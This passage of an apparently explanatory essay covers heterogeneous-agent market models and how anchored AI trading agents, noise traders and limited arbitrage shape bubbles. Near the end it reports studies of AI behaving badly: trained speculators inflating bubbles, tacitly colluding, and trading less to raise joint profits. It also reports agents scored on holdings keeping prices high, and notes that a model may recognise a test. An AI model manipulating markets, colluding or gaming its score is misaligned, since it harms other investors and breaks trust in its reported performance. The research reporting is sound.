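Near the threshold, one full price swing takes about 2π/√(αK) months. That is roughly seven years for the market with k = 0.05, a little over two and a half years with k = 0.5, and just under two years with k = 2. Someone who tests a slow population for a few simulated months could easily mistake part of a cycle for a stable price.

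Kurth and colleagues also conclude that when the share of anchored agents is just below the threshold, the cycle consists of small swings around value, which grow as the share falls further. A small shortfall is therefore less dangerous than in Brock and Hommes' market, where any shortfall eventually makes the price run away.

### Noise near the threshold

Noise trades and news keep moving a real price, so it never settles exactly. *Analytic solutions in a continuous-time financial market model* (2019) therefore calls a market stable when the price's distance from value and its momentum settle into a steady pattern of variation, which can still include large pricing errors.

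Kurth and Bouchaud (2025), in *Stationary Distributions of the Mode-switching Chiarella Model*, derive the size of the typical error when noise is weak enough that trend followers stay far from their limit. Their formula can be combined with the conversion to shares used above. Take the market with k = 0.5 and T = 6.5, whose threshold is 55%, and let noise trades be the only disturbance. Compared with a fully anchored population, the typical error is about:

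- 7.3 times as large with 56% anchored
- 3.2 times as large with 60%
- 1.8 times as large with 70%
- 1.4 times as large with 80%

Raising the anchored share from 56% to 60% therefore improves accuracy more than raising it from 60% to 100%. The threshold is a bad target if the aim is a price close to value, but a share comfortably above it gives most of the benefit.

Kurth and Bouchaud also show that errors can form two clusters, one above value and one below, even when the price would settle without noise. Researchers had assumed that this happens only when the noise-free price would cycle, and that errors otherwise cluster around zero. In one of Kurth and Bouchaud's examples, where trends fade very slowly, the noise-free price settles once K exceeds about 0.05. With noise, the two clusters remain until K reaches 0.1, so the pull must be about twice as strong before the right price becomes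 the most common one.

Stronger noise can also merge the two clusters into one by spreading the errors out until the dip in the middle disappears. This doesn't make the price more accurate, so a single cluster around value is weak evidence that anchored agents are in control.

Estimates from stock market data suggest that noise matters in practice. *Heterogeneous expectations in asset pricing* (2014) fits a model of fundamentalists and trend followers, who can switch groups, to the S&P 500. The fitted model is stable without noise, but adding noise produces bubbles about as long and large as real ones.

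### When agents correct too much at once

More anchored trading is not always better. In Brock and Hommes' market, agents can adjust their orders until buying and selling balance, so anchored agents never push the price past the asset's value. But agents that act in rounds all respond to the same earlier price, and their combined correction can push the price too far.

Let δ be the price impact, the number of dollars the price moves when agents buy one share each on average. An anchored agent trades λ shares per dollar of gap. If only anchored agents trade, each round multiplies the gap by

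1 − δ*n*λ

For the ten anchored agents in the earlier $130 market, δ is 1, *n* is 0.1 and λ is 1, so a tenth of the gap disappears each round. If all hundred agents are anchored and λ is 1.5, the multiplier is −0.5, and the price goes from $130 to $85 and then to $107.50. It overshoots $100 each time but settles. If λ is 2.5, the multiplier is −1.5, and the price goes from $130 to $55 and then to $167.50, although every agent knows the stock is worth $100.

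The price diverges once δ*n*λ exceeds 2. With a price impact of δ = 1 and λ = 2.5, this happens when the anchored share *n* is above 80%. At the same price impact, the language models that Ross and colleagues measured, with λ between about 1.15 and 1.51, would make the price overshoot but then settle.

In *Intermittent chaos in a model of financial markets with heterogeneous agents*, Kaizoji finds a similar limit on the number of traders. Half of the traders are fundamentalists and half are chartists, who expect the price to move toward a slowly updated average of past prices. With Kaizoji's settings, the price settles if there are fewer than about 1,090 traders. Above that number, it alternates between too high and too low, and with even more traders it becomes chaotic.

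In the same model, a market made up only of fundamentalists becomes unstable above about 670 traders. This limit is lower than in the mixed market because fundamentalists react more strongly to a wrong price than chartists do. With 800 traders, replacing every chartist with a fundamentalist would therefore make a stable market unstable. This holds only if each order moves the price by the same amount, however many traders there are. If the price responds to the average order instead, adding traders in the same proportions does not affect stability.

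A simple remedy is to let agents act one after another and see the new price each time. With the same facts, the hundred agents with λ = 2.5 that destabilize the price when they trade all at once would then bring it from $130 to about $102.40 in one pass, since each would remove 2.5% of the remaining gap.

Acting in rounds causes another problem when there are trend followers. In the original $130 market, the ten anchored agents ended the boom and the price fell below value. If the rules stay the same, the price keeps falling to about $31, and every later swing is larger than the last. If the anchored agents are richer and each trades five times as much, the price turns sooner, but the swings still grow by about 8% per round.

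Strengthening the correction doesn't help because the trend followers extrapolate only the last price change. A stronger correction is itself a larger price change, so it sets off more trend following in the next round. Reducing the number of trend followers does help. The swings die out, though very slowly, once at least 11 of the 70 trend followers become anchored. In that market, the threshold is an anchored share of 20% at any correction strength short of severe overshooting.

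Stronger corrections help if trend followers average over many rounds, because a single correction then has little effect on their signal. This is why a large k lowers the required anchored share so much in Chiarella's model. For AI agents that watch the latest price and act in step, it is safer to assume that stronger corrections can't make up for too few anchored agents.

### Gaps too small to trade on

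For an anchored agent whose estimate of value could easily be 15% off, a 5% gap is no reason to trade. Kurth and colleagues therefore consider a version in which anchored agents respond weakly to small gaps and strongly to large ones. They replace K(V − P) with

K(V − P) + K₃(V − P)³

The cubic term is tiny when the price is near value and grows quickly as the gap between them widens. If K is zero, tripling the gap makes the response 27 times as strong.

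Close to value, the anchored agents hardly trade, so they can't stop a small error from growing. They help there only by not being trend followers, in which case the required share rises to 1 − 1/T. Further from value, the cubic term dominates and turns the price back. A modest anchored share may therefore be enough for safety, by preventing large bubbles, but far too small to keep the price accurate.

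An agent can also miss a gap between price and value because of how it estimates value. Baumann and Janischewski mention models that approximate fundamental value by a moving average of past prices. In a long boom, this average rises along with the price, so the agent underestimates the gap. Such an agent seems anchored while prices are calm but is poorly anchored in a boom, when anchoring is needed.

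### Two centuries of prices

Kurth and colleagues fitted both versions of the model to monthly price histories of 27 assets, with data from 1791 to 2015. The method estimates each asset's value along with the strengths of the groups.

The estimates suggest that prices move far more than value. For stock indices, volatility from noise trades is about four times the volatility of value. The ratio is similar for commodities, about six for currencies and about fourteen for bonds. The bond ratio is high mainly because the value of a government bond is steady, not because bond traders are unusually erratic. Trend followers add little to month-to-month volatility, but they help keep price and value apart for long periods.

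In the version without the cubic term, F is below the threshold of 1 for every asset, and the highest value is about 0.84, for live cattle. By this measure, none of these markets has enough trend following to produce a cycle in the absence of noise.

Prices still don't stay close to value. Under the cubic version, the estimated pull on US stocks is practically zero when the price is 10% too high and about 2.7% a month when it is 65% too high. In six of the seven stock indices, K is slightly negative, so small errors tend to grow.

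When K is negative, the price has two resting points. For Australian stocks, these are estimated at about 23% above value and 19% below it. If nobody pushes the price back while the error is moderate, it spends most of its time away from value, even if trend followers don't create a cycle.

The direct evidence for this two-sided pattern is weaker than the fitted model suggests. Kurth and colleagues found clear evidence that the estimated errors form two clusters for 6 of the 27 assets, including British, Australian and Japanese stocks. When they simulated the fitted model for much longer, 18 assets showed two clusters, including all seven stock indices. The test is known to miss the pattern in small samples, and longer series make it easier to detect. But the simulated data come from the cubic model, so they can't show that the model is right.

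The estimate of value also matters. Kurth and colleagues found no clear sign of two clusters in the US index itself, but Schmitt and Westerhoff had earlier found them in the S&P 500 using a value calculated from dividends. Lux (2021) concludes in *Can heterogeneous agent models explain the alleged mispricing of the S&P 500?* that models of mixed traders go "some way" in explaining that pattern.

Even a perfect fit would not determine how many investors are anchored, because prices depend on K, the anchored share multiplied by the anchored agents' strength, and many combinations give the same K. For US stocks, the version without the cubic term gives a K of 0.027. This could mean that 54% of the market is anchored with a strength of 0.05, or that 5.4% is anchored with a strength of 0.5.

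## Noise-trader risk: why anchored agents hold back

The formulas in the previous section treat the strength of anchored trading as given. But a cautious trader sells less of an overpriced stock when its price is harder to predict, and noise traders can make it very hard to predict. De Long and colleagues built their 1990 model around this problem. Their model has no trend followers, so the price never runs away, but the anchored agents don't bring it all the way to value.

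### Two assets that pay the same

Traders in the model choose between two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, every period forever. The safe asset always costs 1, because anyone can create a unit or cash one in at that price. The other asset works like a stock, with a fixed supply of one share per trader, so its price depends on demand. Since the two assets make identical payments, the stock's fundamental value is also 1.

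Each trader lives for two periods. It buys stock when young and has to sell it when old, at whatever price the next generation will pay. Each trader maximizes its expected wealth minus γ times the variance of that wealth, where γ measures risk aversion.

The anchored agents forecast the next price correctly on average. The noise traders all overestimate it by the same amount, s, which varies at random from period to period with a mean of s\* and a variance of σ². If s\* is positive, the noise traders are optimistic on average, though s can be negative in some periods.

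An anchored agent knows what the stock is worth, but not what noise traders will believe when it has to close its position. Suppose the $100 stock trades at $110, and next period the price has a 60% chance of falling to $100 and a 40% chance of rising to $120. An agent that sells short, by selling a borrowed share now and buying one back next period, makes $2 on average but has a 40% chance of losing $10. If the two possible prices were $104 and $114, with the same probabilities, the average profit would still be $2, but the agent would sell four times as many shares. This is because its order is proportional to the expected profit divided by the variance of the price, and the variance is a quarter as large.

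Noise-trader risk is the danger that a mistaken belief becomes more extreme before it fades. It is the only risk in this model, because the dividends are certain.

### The price at each anchored share

When traders' total demand equals the number of shares, the price is

p = 1 + (1 − *n*)(s − s\*)/(1 + r) + (1 − *n*)s\*/r − 2γ(1 − *n*)²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

The 1 is the fundamental value. The next term is the price swing caused by noise traders being more or less optimistic than usual. The term with s\*/r is the effect of their average optimism, which can be large because today's buyers expect to resell to a generation that will be just as optimistic. The last term is a discount for noise-trader risk. Nobody will pay full value for a stock they might have to sell when noise traders are pessimistic, so this term lowers the price even when noise traders are right on average.

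The table applies the formula to a $100 stock, with r = 0.05, σ = 0.1, s\* = 0.01 and γ = 1. Noise traders therefore overestimate the next price by $1 on average, with a standard deviation of $10.

| Anchored share | Standard deviation of price | Effect of average optimism | Discount for risk | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7.62 | +$16.00 | −$23.22 | $92.78 |
| 50% | $4.76 | +$10.00 | −$9.07 | $100.93 |
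| 80% | $1.90 | +$4.00 | −$1.45 | $102.55 |

The swings shrink in proportion to the share of noise traders, with no threshold, so each extra anchored agent helps about as much as the last. In the markets with trend followers, a few more anchored agents near the threshold could determine whether the price stays stable or runs away.

The average price is close to the correct $100 at a 50% anchored share, because optimism and the discount for risk nearly cancel out. At 80%, the average is further from $100, because the discount is mostly gone but some of the optimism remains. The typical error, which includes both the price swings and the error in the average, still falls as the anchored share rises, from about $10.50 to $4.85 and then $3.18. The anchored share needed in a market like this depends on how large an error is acceptable.

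The model also shows why anchored agents don't always trade with the same strength. When their share rises from 20% to 80%, the variance of the price falls to a sixteenth, so each anchored agent trades 16 times as many shares per dollar of mispricing. But the noise traders dislike risk too, so they also bet 16 times as heavily on their mistake. As a result, the anchored agents' larger trades don't make the price swings disappear any faster.

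De Long and colleagues note that many real investors neither trade on noise nor bet against it, but keep a constant share of their wealth in stocks. If these passive investors make up a large part of the market, even a few noise traders can move the price a lot, because few anchored agents take the other side. Counting only the noise traders can therefore understate the market's risk.

### Friedman's argument

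In a 1953 essay defending floating exchange rates, Milton Friedman argued that traders who destabilize prices buy high, sell low and eventually disappear. According to *The Antagonists* (Tavlas, 2024), he was disputing Ragnar Nurkse's claim, based mainly on the history of the French franc between 1922 and 1926, that speculators destabilize floating currencies. Friedman replied that the franc's speculators had been right, because economic forces were already pushing most European currencies down against the dollar.

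Friedman's general argument is more careful than its critics sometimes suggest, because it is a claim about averages. Tavlas notes that Friedman expected exchange rates to overshoot and undershoot repeatedly on the way to a new level, so a price that is wrong for a while doesn't refute him. But he offered no data, so the argument depends on its logic.

De Long and colleagues accept part of that logic. Their noise traders buy most when other noise traders are also buying and the price is highest, which costs them money. But optimistic noise traders also hold more of the stock than anchored agents do. If fear of the risk that noise traders create has made the stock cheap, it pays a better return than the safe asset, and noise traders can profit by collecting more of that return.

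They earn more on average than anchored agents if s\* is positive and

1 − *n* > (1 + r)²(s\*² + σ²)/(2γσ²s\*)

The right side is smallest when s\* equals σ and grows without limit as s\* gets very small or very large. Noise traders with little optimism hold hardly any extra stock, while very optimistic ones push up the price until the stock no longer pays a good return.

For the market in the table, the right side is about 56. The share of noise traders can't exceed 1, so they earn less than anchored agents at every anchored share, as Friedman would predict. If σ and s\* are both 0.01 and γ rises to 200, the right side falls to 0.55, and noise traders earn more whenever the anchored share is below about 45%. Raising γ to 200 is an enormous increase in risk aversion. When dividends are certain, noise traders can earn more than anchored agents only if traders are very cautious.

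Noise traders can more easily earn more than anchored agents when dividends are uncertain. The stock then has to pay a higher return even if there are hardly any noise traders, so a few optimists who hold more of it will earn more on average. In the market from the table, if the dividend on the $100 stock has a standard deviation of $10, noise traders earn more as long as they are less than about 2% of the population.

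### Higher returns without higher welfare

Noise traders who earn more than anchored agents are still worse off by their own standards. They choose how much stock to hold using a wrong forecast, so they take risks they would reject if they knew the true odds. In the very cautious market, when 20% of agents are anchored, noise traders earn about 31 cents more per period than anchored agents, on the scale of a $100 stock. They would need about another 43 cents per period to be as well off as the anchored agents.

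The anchored agents gain from the presence of noise traders, whose mistakes they can trade against, because they can still choose to hold only the safe asset. That doesn't make noise trading good for the economy. The supply of stock is fixed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, but *The Size and Incidence of the Losses from Noise Trading* (de Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) finds that the added risk can reduce an economy's capital stock and consumption.

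The difference between returns and welfare matters if new traders copy successful ones. De Long and colleagues consider a population in which a few traders in each generation switch to whichever strategy has just earned more. In the very cautious market, this copying creates a threshold at a 45% anchored share, although the price equation itself has none. Above the threshold, anchored agents earn more and tend to take over. If their share is lower, noise traders earn more, attract converts and make the price even riskier, which discourages the remaining anchored agents from betting against them.

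With the uncertain dividends described above, noise traders in the table's market would settle at about 2% of the population instead of disappearing. Their share would fall toward zero if new traders copied whoever had done better after allowing for risk. But De Long and colleagues think people more often look at returns and take a high return as a sign of skill.

### Whether noise traders survive

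A strategy can spread by being copied, but Friedman's argument is about wealth, and high average returns don't guarantee that a trader stays rich. Suppose a bet multiplies a trader's wealth by 1.8 or by 0.4 each round, with equal chances. Average wealth grows by 10% a round and reaches 6.7 times its starting level after 20 rounds. But the median trader has less than 4% of their starting wealth left, because the average depends on a few very lucky traders. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that their noise traders might likewise be almost certain to end up poor.

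Later models reached different answers. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) reviews several. In a 1991 model by De Long's group, traders with wrong beliefs could outgrow rational ones, but the model assumed that they stop affecting prices once they are poor. In models by Alvaro Sandroni and by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, prices respond to everyone's trades, traders consume along the way, and those with wrong beliefs die out.

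Kogan and colleagues then question whether noise traders would lose their influence by dying out. They give an example in which a stock will pay between 0 and 1, and a bond will pay exactly 1. With no noise trader, the stock costs half as much as the bond. They then add a noise trader who buys claims to nearly all of the economy's output in the outcomes where the stock pays almost nothing. By their formulas, this trader can cut the stock's price to a quarter of the bond's with only about 3% of all wealth. Everyone else would be left with almost nothing in those outcomes, so they will pay a great deal for the bond's certain payment.

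This trader's demands are extreme, but the paper also finds a milder version of the effect in a long-running market. A persistently over-pessimistic trader loses nearly all its relative wealth, yet is likely to keep a large effect on the price for much of the market's life. Measuring groups by their wealth can therefore miss a small group that bets heavily on rare events.

*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) examines when Friedman's conclusion holds. It assumes markets without trading frictions, where traders can bet on any outcome. If either the economy's total output or traders' relative risk aversion (how strongly they dislike risking a given fraction of their consumption) is limited, traders with worse forecasts eventually lose both their wealth and their influence. If neither is limited, traders with worse forecasts can survive when risk aversion grows fast enough compared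 with the disagreement between traders.

Friedman's conclusion therefore holds eventually in a broad class of idealized markets. But De Long and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Stephen Figlewski that noise traders may take a very long time to lose most of their money when uncertainty about value makes informed traders cautious. So selection is not a reliable source of anchored agents for a market that will run for a month.

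Carlson and Osler (1998), in *Rational Speculators and Exchange Rate Volatility*, challenge another part of the argument, that informed speculators always calm prices. In their model of a currency market, speculators dampen the effects of temporary changes in trade but amplify the effects of interest-rate changes, because a higher interest rate makes them all want more of the currency. A few speculators reduce volatility, while a large number increase it. Some of that volatility reflects real news about interest rates rather than mispricing, but the result is another reason why replacing all the other traders with informed ones might not produce the calmest price.

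### How far the model applies to AI agents

AI agents can have short horizons even though they don't age. In the model, a two-period life stands in for pressures such as the reviews that pension funds give their money managers every three years. An AI agent's owner may similarly judge it on last month's results and withdraw its money while it is losing.

The result depends heavily on short horizons. If noise traders' beliefs usually return to normal within a month, an agent that can wait a year faces little risk. De Long and colleagues point out that a trader who could hold its position forever would face no noise-trader risk. It could buy the cheaper of the two assets, sell the other short and use the dividends from the first to pay those it owes on the second. A single trader like this could push the price to its fundamental value. In theory, one AI agent with permanent funding could therefore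 replace a large share of anchored agents, provided nobody ever makes it close its position.

Noise-trader risk also can't explain every overpriced laboratory market. In Henning and colleagues' market, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. An agent that sells a share at 20 earns at least as much interest on the cash as the share could pay in dividends, so it is certain to finish ahead of one that keeps the share until the buyback. An agent that doesn't sell at 20 has either misjudged the value or hopes to sell at a higher price later.

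Risk aversion is easier to change in AI agents than in people, because developers can influence it through instructions and training. An agent told to sell a fixed number of shares per dollar of overpricing won't sell less when the price becomes volatile. If anchored agents have a quarter of the noise traders' risk aversion, each one offsets as much noise trading as four ordinary anchored agents. In the market from the table, a 20% share of these agents would reduce the price swings to $4.76, the same as a 50% share of ordinary anchored agents. Their owners would still need to be able to afford the losses if the price moved further from value.

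The assumption that noise traders share a mistake may fit AI agents better than people, since many agents can be copies of one model. Suppose instead that half of 100 agents are noise traders whose errors vary independently. The standard deviation of the price falls from $4.76 to about 67 cents, and the discount for risk falls from $9.07 to 18 cents. But the price isn't necessarily more accurate, because a bias that all the noise traders have doesn't cancel out. Their average optimism still adds $10, and with hardly any discount to offset it, the average price rises to about $110.

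Shared errors do more damage when they last. The formula assumes that noise traders form a new belief every period, but a misreading built into a model could last until someone replaces the model. De Long and colleagues also model persistent beliefs. If 90% of an unusual belief carries over to the next period, and the overall spread of beliefs stays the same, price swings are seven times as large. At a 50% anchored share, the standard deviation rises from $4.76 to about $33. Anchored agents have less reason to trade against such a belief because they expect only a small part of the error to disappear before they have to sell.

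AI noise traders may be more predictable than human ones, which would reduce the risk. If an anchored agent can run the same model as the noise traders, it can test how they would react to a given piece of news, but it can't know which news they will see tomorrow. Even an agent that forecasts their behavior well may not trade against them, since buying before they do may be more profitable.

Owners who choose AI agents by recent profit reproduce the copying rule that can keep noise traders in the market. Judging agents by risk-adjusted profit would favor the anchored ones in this model, but an owner needs a long record to tell a good strategy from a lucky one.

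## Limited capital, poor coordination and the profit from riding a bubble

The anchored agents in De Long and colleagues' model hold back because they dislike risk. Agents who don't mind risk can also fail to correct a wrong price. They may run out of money, they may each wait for the others to sell first, or they may earn more by pushing the price further from value. Adding more informed agents has a different effect in each case, and in the last it can widen the gap between price and value.

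### Money that leaves when the price gets worse

In textbooks, arbitrage means buying something cheaply in one market and selling it for more in another, without risk or money of one's own. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show that it can require capital and lose money. Suppose the same German bond contract trades at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys one in London, sells one in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If the prices meet, the trader earns 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another 5,000. A trader who doesn't have it must close the position at a loss, even though the contracts are identical.

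Most people who know enough to find such errors trade with other people's money. When a trade loses money, their clients don't understand it well enough to tell whether the cause was bad luck or a bad manager. They reasonably withdraw some of their money, but they do so just when the trade has become more attractive.

Shleifer and Vishny's model has one unit of an asset worth 1, and the price is certain to reach 1 at date 3. At date 1, pessimistic noise traders spend only 0.70 on the asset. The anchored agents invest all of their 0.20, which raises the price to 0.90.

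At date 2, the noise traders either come to their senses, and the price goes to 1, or become more pessimistic and support a price of only 0.60. If the anchored agents still had 0.20 to invest in the bad case, the price would be 0.80. But they bought at 0.90 and have lost money. For every 1% that their investment loses, their funds shrink by 1.2%, because clients withdraw money on top of the loss. The price p and the remaining funds W therefore depend on each other:

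p = 0.60 + W

W = 0.20 − 1.2 × 0.20 × (1 − p/0.90)

The solution is a price of 0.764 and funds of 0.164, matching Shleifer and Vishny's figures. The noise traders' support fell by 0.10, but the price fell by almost 0.14. The anchored agents sold some of their holdings between dates 1 and 2, reducing their share of the asset from 22.2% to 21.4%, even though the return from holding it to date 3 had risen from 11% to 31%.

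Most of the extra fall comes from the trading loss itself. If clients withdrew nothing, the price would still drop to 0.771. Withdrawals matter much more when clients are nervous. If funds shrank by 3% for every 1% lost, the anchored agents would have nothing left and the price would be 0.60, the same as without them.

The agents in this example invest everything at date 1 only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below about 35%. If it is 50%, they hold some money back. The price then starts lower, at 0.874, but falls only to 0.777 in the bad case.

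The anchored agents' total funds are therefore a poor guide to how well they can defend the price. Shleifer and Vishny point out that traders whose funds don't depend on past results could undo the damage. If such traders bring another 0.05 to the market at date 2, the price rises by 0.068, to 0.832, because the other agents lose less and keep more of their clients. If the original agents had instead started with an extra 0.05 and invested it all at date 1, the price at date 2 would be only 0.804.

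New funds are the most exposed, since clients have little else to judge them by. *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* fits a model to hedge fund data and estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up about 1.5 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. For managers who survive the first year, the cost falls to 0.8 points. Contracts that temporarily stop clients from withdrawing money reduce the problem but don't remove it.

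### A bubble that every informed trader knows about

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), the informed traders are indifferent to risk and together have enough money to correct the price. The bubble can still last long after they have all noticed it, because none of them can end it alone.

In the model, a stock price grows faster than the interest rate. Good news justifies this growth until some random moment, after which enthusiasts keep the price growing anyway. The informed traders discover the overpricing one after another over a fixed period, and none of them knows whether they were among the first or the last to do so. The bubble bursts when a given fraction of them have sold or, if too few sell, when it reaches a maximum size.

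A trader who stays in the market earns the price's extra growth over interest, G per month, but risks being caught in the crash. Let h be the chance per month that the bubble bursts, and let b be the part of the price that would disappear. The trader should sell when

h × b = G

Selling earlier gives up too much growth, and selling later takes too much risk. The chance h depends on when the others plan to sell, and they are all making the same calculation. Levin (2006), in lecture notes titled *Bubbles and Crashes*, goes through the solution step by step. If q is the monthly chance that the good news runs out, and m is the number of months until enough traders know about the bubble to burst it, they burst it when its share of the price reaches

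b\* = G × (1 − exp(−qm))/q

The bubble continues after the informed traders know about it if b\* is larger than the bubble's size at month m. If the stock's true value grows at the interest rate once the good news has run out, this condition reduces to G > q, meaning that the extra growth per month must be greater than the monthly chance that the growth stops being justified. If b\* is also larger than the bubble's maximum size, the informed traders never burst it.

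Suppose the extra growth is 5% a month, q is 1%, and the informed traders find out at an even rate over 24 months. Suppose also that the bubble's maximum size is large enough not to matter.

| Share of informed traders who must sell | Months until that many know | Further months each one waits | Bubble's share of the price when it bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 0.9 | 29% |
| 50% | 12 | 4.7 | 57% |
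| 75% | 18 | 16.7 | 82% |

In the last row, the bubble lasts nearly 35 months. By the time it bursts, every informed trader has known about it for almost 11 months, and the price is more than five times the value.

Here the question is how many traders must sell at once. If bursting the bubble takes 100 sellers and 200 traders are informed, half of them must sell. With 400 informed traders of the same size, only a quarter must sell, and the bubble ends after about 7 months instead of 17. This is mostly because the number of sellers reaches 100 sooner, but each trader also waits less before selling, since a crash is more likely in any given month.

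The traders can't reason their way out of the bubble because they don't all know when it started. If they did, each would want to sell just before the others, and this would bring the selling forward until no bubble could form. After 24 months, every trader knows about the bubble, but the last one to find out still thinks it might have been the first, so it can't be sure that the others know.

AI agents might do better than people here if they all read the same accounts on the same day. If the informed traders learned of the bubble over one month instead of 24, and half of them had to sell to burst it, it would burst when it made up about 2.5% of the price. However, Abreu and Brunnermeier also use the delay to represent differences of opinion about when the crash will come, and agents who agree exactly on what a stock is worth can still disagree about that.

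A public event can burst the bubble even if it contains no news about the stock's value, because it lets the traders sell at the same time. But if too few of them respond, the traders learn that the bubble has survived and can expect it to last a while longer, so even those who had already sold will buy back in.

An informed trader can't easily create such a moment by making an announcement. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002) note in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* that any trader, informed or not, would like to make statements that move the price in its favor. An anchored agent that publishes proof of the stock's value avoids this objection, but the others can't learn from the proof when to sell.

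### Buying early to set off trend followers

In another 1990 paper, *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, De Long, Shleifer and two colleagues described a case in which more informed traders make the price worse rather than better. As Abreu and Brunnermeier summarize it, informed traders respond to good news by pushing the price up, which leads trend followers to buy in the next period. The informed traders then sell to them at a profit.

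A hypothetical stock trades at $100 and will pay out its full value in round 3. A few traders learn in round 1 that it will pay $110, and everyone else learns this in round 2. Trend followers also arrive in round 2, and for every $1 that the price rose in round 1, their buying adds 50 cents to the price.

If the informed traders do nothing, the price stays at $100 in round 1 and rises to the correct price of $110 in round 2. If they buy in round 1 until the price reaches $110, the trend followers add $5 and the price in round 2 is $115, so buying at $110 is profitable. Buying at $115 is still profitable, because the next price would be $117.50. Buying stops being profitable at $120, because the next price would also be $120.

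The stock is now $10 too expensive only because some traders knew the truth early. The trend followers who buy at $120 get back $110. If the informed traders had less money and could lift the price only to $104, the round 2 price would be $112, which is $2 too high. In this market, adding informed money makes the round 2 price worse until the overpricing reaches $10.

These traders know exactly what the stock is worth, but they aren't anchored agents, because they keep buying after the price reaches that value. An anchored agent would stop at $110. Buying up to that price would still cause $5 of overpricing in round 2, but traders who exploit the trend followers double it. Counting everyone who knows the facts as anchored could therefore lead us to mistake a destabilizing effect for a stabilizing one.

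### AI speculators that learn to exploit trend followers

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studies AI speculators in a similar market. It has positive-feedback investors (trend followers), arbitrageurs with limited capital, and a few large speculators with information about changes in value. The speculators are programs trained by reinforcement learning, so they try different trades and gradually favor those that have earned the most. They also have a planning module, which lets them account for how a trade now will affect the market later.

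*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the results of this work by Goldstein, Dou and Yan Ji. When the stock's value rises, the planning programs buy together and push the price well above that value. They then sell, and the price returns to value. Their profits come from the trend followers. Simpler programs that only react to past results don't produce this pattern.

Nobody tells the programs to manipulate the price, and they don't communicate. Cooperation is also hard to maintain, because each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others once the bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish one that didn't cooperate. Dou reports that the programs overcome this with rules that depend on the price. In the simpler versions Goldstein describes, a program trades cautiously while the price stays within some limit and aggressively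 once the price passes it, which makes failing to cooperate costly.

The programs converge on this destabilizing strategy when trend following is strong, which is also when a market most needs anchored agents. Informed speculators may therefore be least helpful at those times. But the study included only a few large speculators, and it doesn't show that thousands of small ones could coordinate in the same way.

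Informed programs can also weaken the correction without creating a bubble. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) finds that AI speculators can learn to trade less on their information, which raises their joint profits and makes the price less informative. In a market with little noise, they learn that aggressive trading leads to retaliation. In a very noisy market, they learn to avoid aggressive trading after a few bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". The effect largely disappears at intermediate levels of noise. Where it occurs, it affects the price in much the same way as having fewer anchored agents.

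The way developers score an agent can also give it a reason to prefer a high price. In *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), a market maker and a trader each try to maximize the value of their own portfolio, and simple learning rules lead them to keep the price above the asset's underlying value. The higher price makes both look richer because they hold the asset. An agent scored on the current market value of its holdings has the same reason not to trade against a bubble.

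These results all come from simulated markets, using learning programs much simpler than the language-model agents now in use. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because the algorithms can't tell that they are in an experiment. But the simulated market also has to resemble a real one, including in the number of speculators and how predictably trend followers react. A language model might also recognize from its instructions that it is being tested.

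### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

The technology boom of the late 1990s is the best-known test of how real informed traders behave in a bubble. In April 1999, the online travel company Priceline.com had a market value of $30 billion, more than all the major US airlines combined. Abreu and Brunnermeier cite it as a stock that professionals agreed was overpriced but did not trade against.

Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel examined hedge funds' reported shareholdings in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004). They found that the funds invested heavily in technology stocks during the bubble and avoided much of the crash by reducing their holdings of particular stocks before those stocks fell. This looks more like riding the bubble than failing to notice it. However, the reports list the shares that funds own but not their bets on falling prices, so some funds may have bet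 against technology stocks in ways the data don't show.

Two funds illustrate why managers found it hard to avoid overvalued technology stocks. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew the stocks were overvalued but held them anyway. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, and he resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. Julian Robertson was right about the price and refused to buy technology stocks, but his Tiger fund closed because its returns couldn't keep up with those of funds that bought them.

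### When arbitrage works

Bubbles that grow for years are memorable partly because they are unusual. Lecture slides by Brunnermeier quote the classic efficient-market argument that sophisticated traders, if there are many of them, may burst bubbles before they really get under way. Models of failed arbitrage are compatible with this in most markets most of the time. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, arbitrageurs make money on average and move prices toward value. They fail to correct prices in extreme cases, when they have already committed their funds and the price moves even further from value.

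Even clients who follow past performance can help a price recover. Shleifer and Vishny point out that if the recovery is gradual, the first gains bring clients' money back, and this money speeds up the rest. Real clients may also take a while to leave, and a fund with many different trades won't usually lose on all of them at once.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's 2002 paper concludes that arbitrage eventually works, but with a delay. It considers a mispricing that stays the same size instead of growing. Betting against the mispricing has a running cost, such as the fee for borrowing shares to sell. Traders act as soon as they learn of the mispricing if it exceeds a threshold, given by the earlier formula for b\* with this running cost in place of the extra growth G. If the cost is 1% a month and the other numbers are those in the middle row of the table, the threshold is about 11%. The growing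 bubble in that row reached 57% because riding it paid 5% a month.

In the 2002 model, large errors therefore disappear sooner than small ones. The model also predicts that overpricing lasts longer than underpricing, because selling borrowed shares usually costs more than buying and holding shares. An anchored population might correct errors well when they stay the same size but poorly when they keep growing.

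AI agents could strengthen the case for arbitrage. Shleifer and Vishny describe an ideal market with a very large number of tiny arbitrageurs, each betting so little that neither a shortage of money nor fear of risk limits them. They reject this picture because millions of small traders don't usually have the knowledge that arbitrage requires. Cheap AI agents might now supply it. A million small accounts, each with an anchored agent, could replace a few specialized funds, provided that the owners don't switch their agents off after a bad month and the agents don't all make the same mistakes.

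### Agents without money

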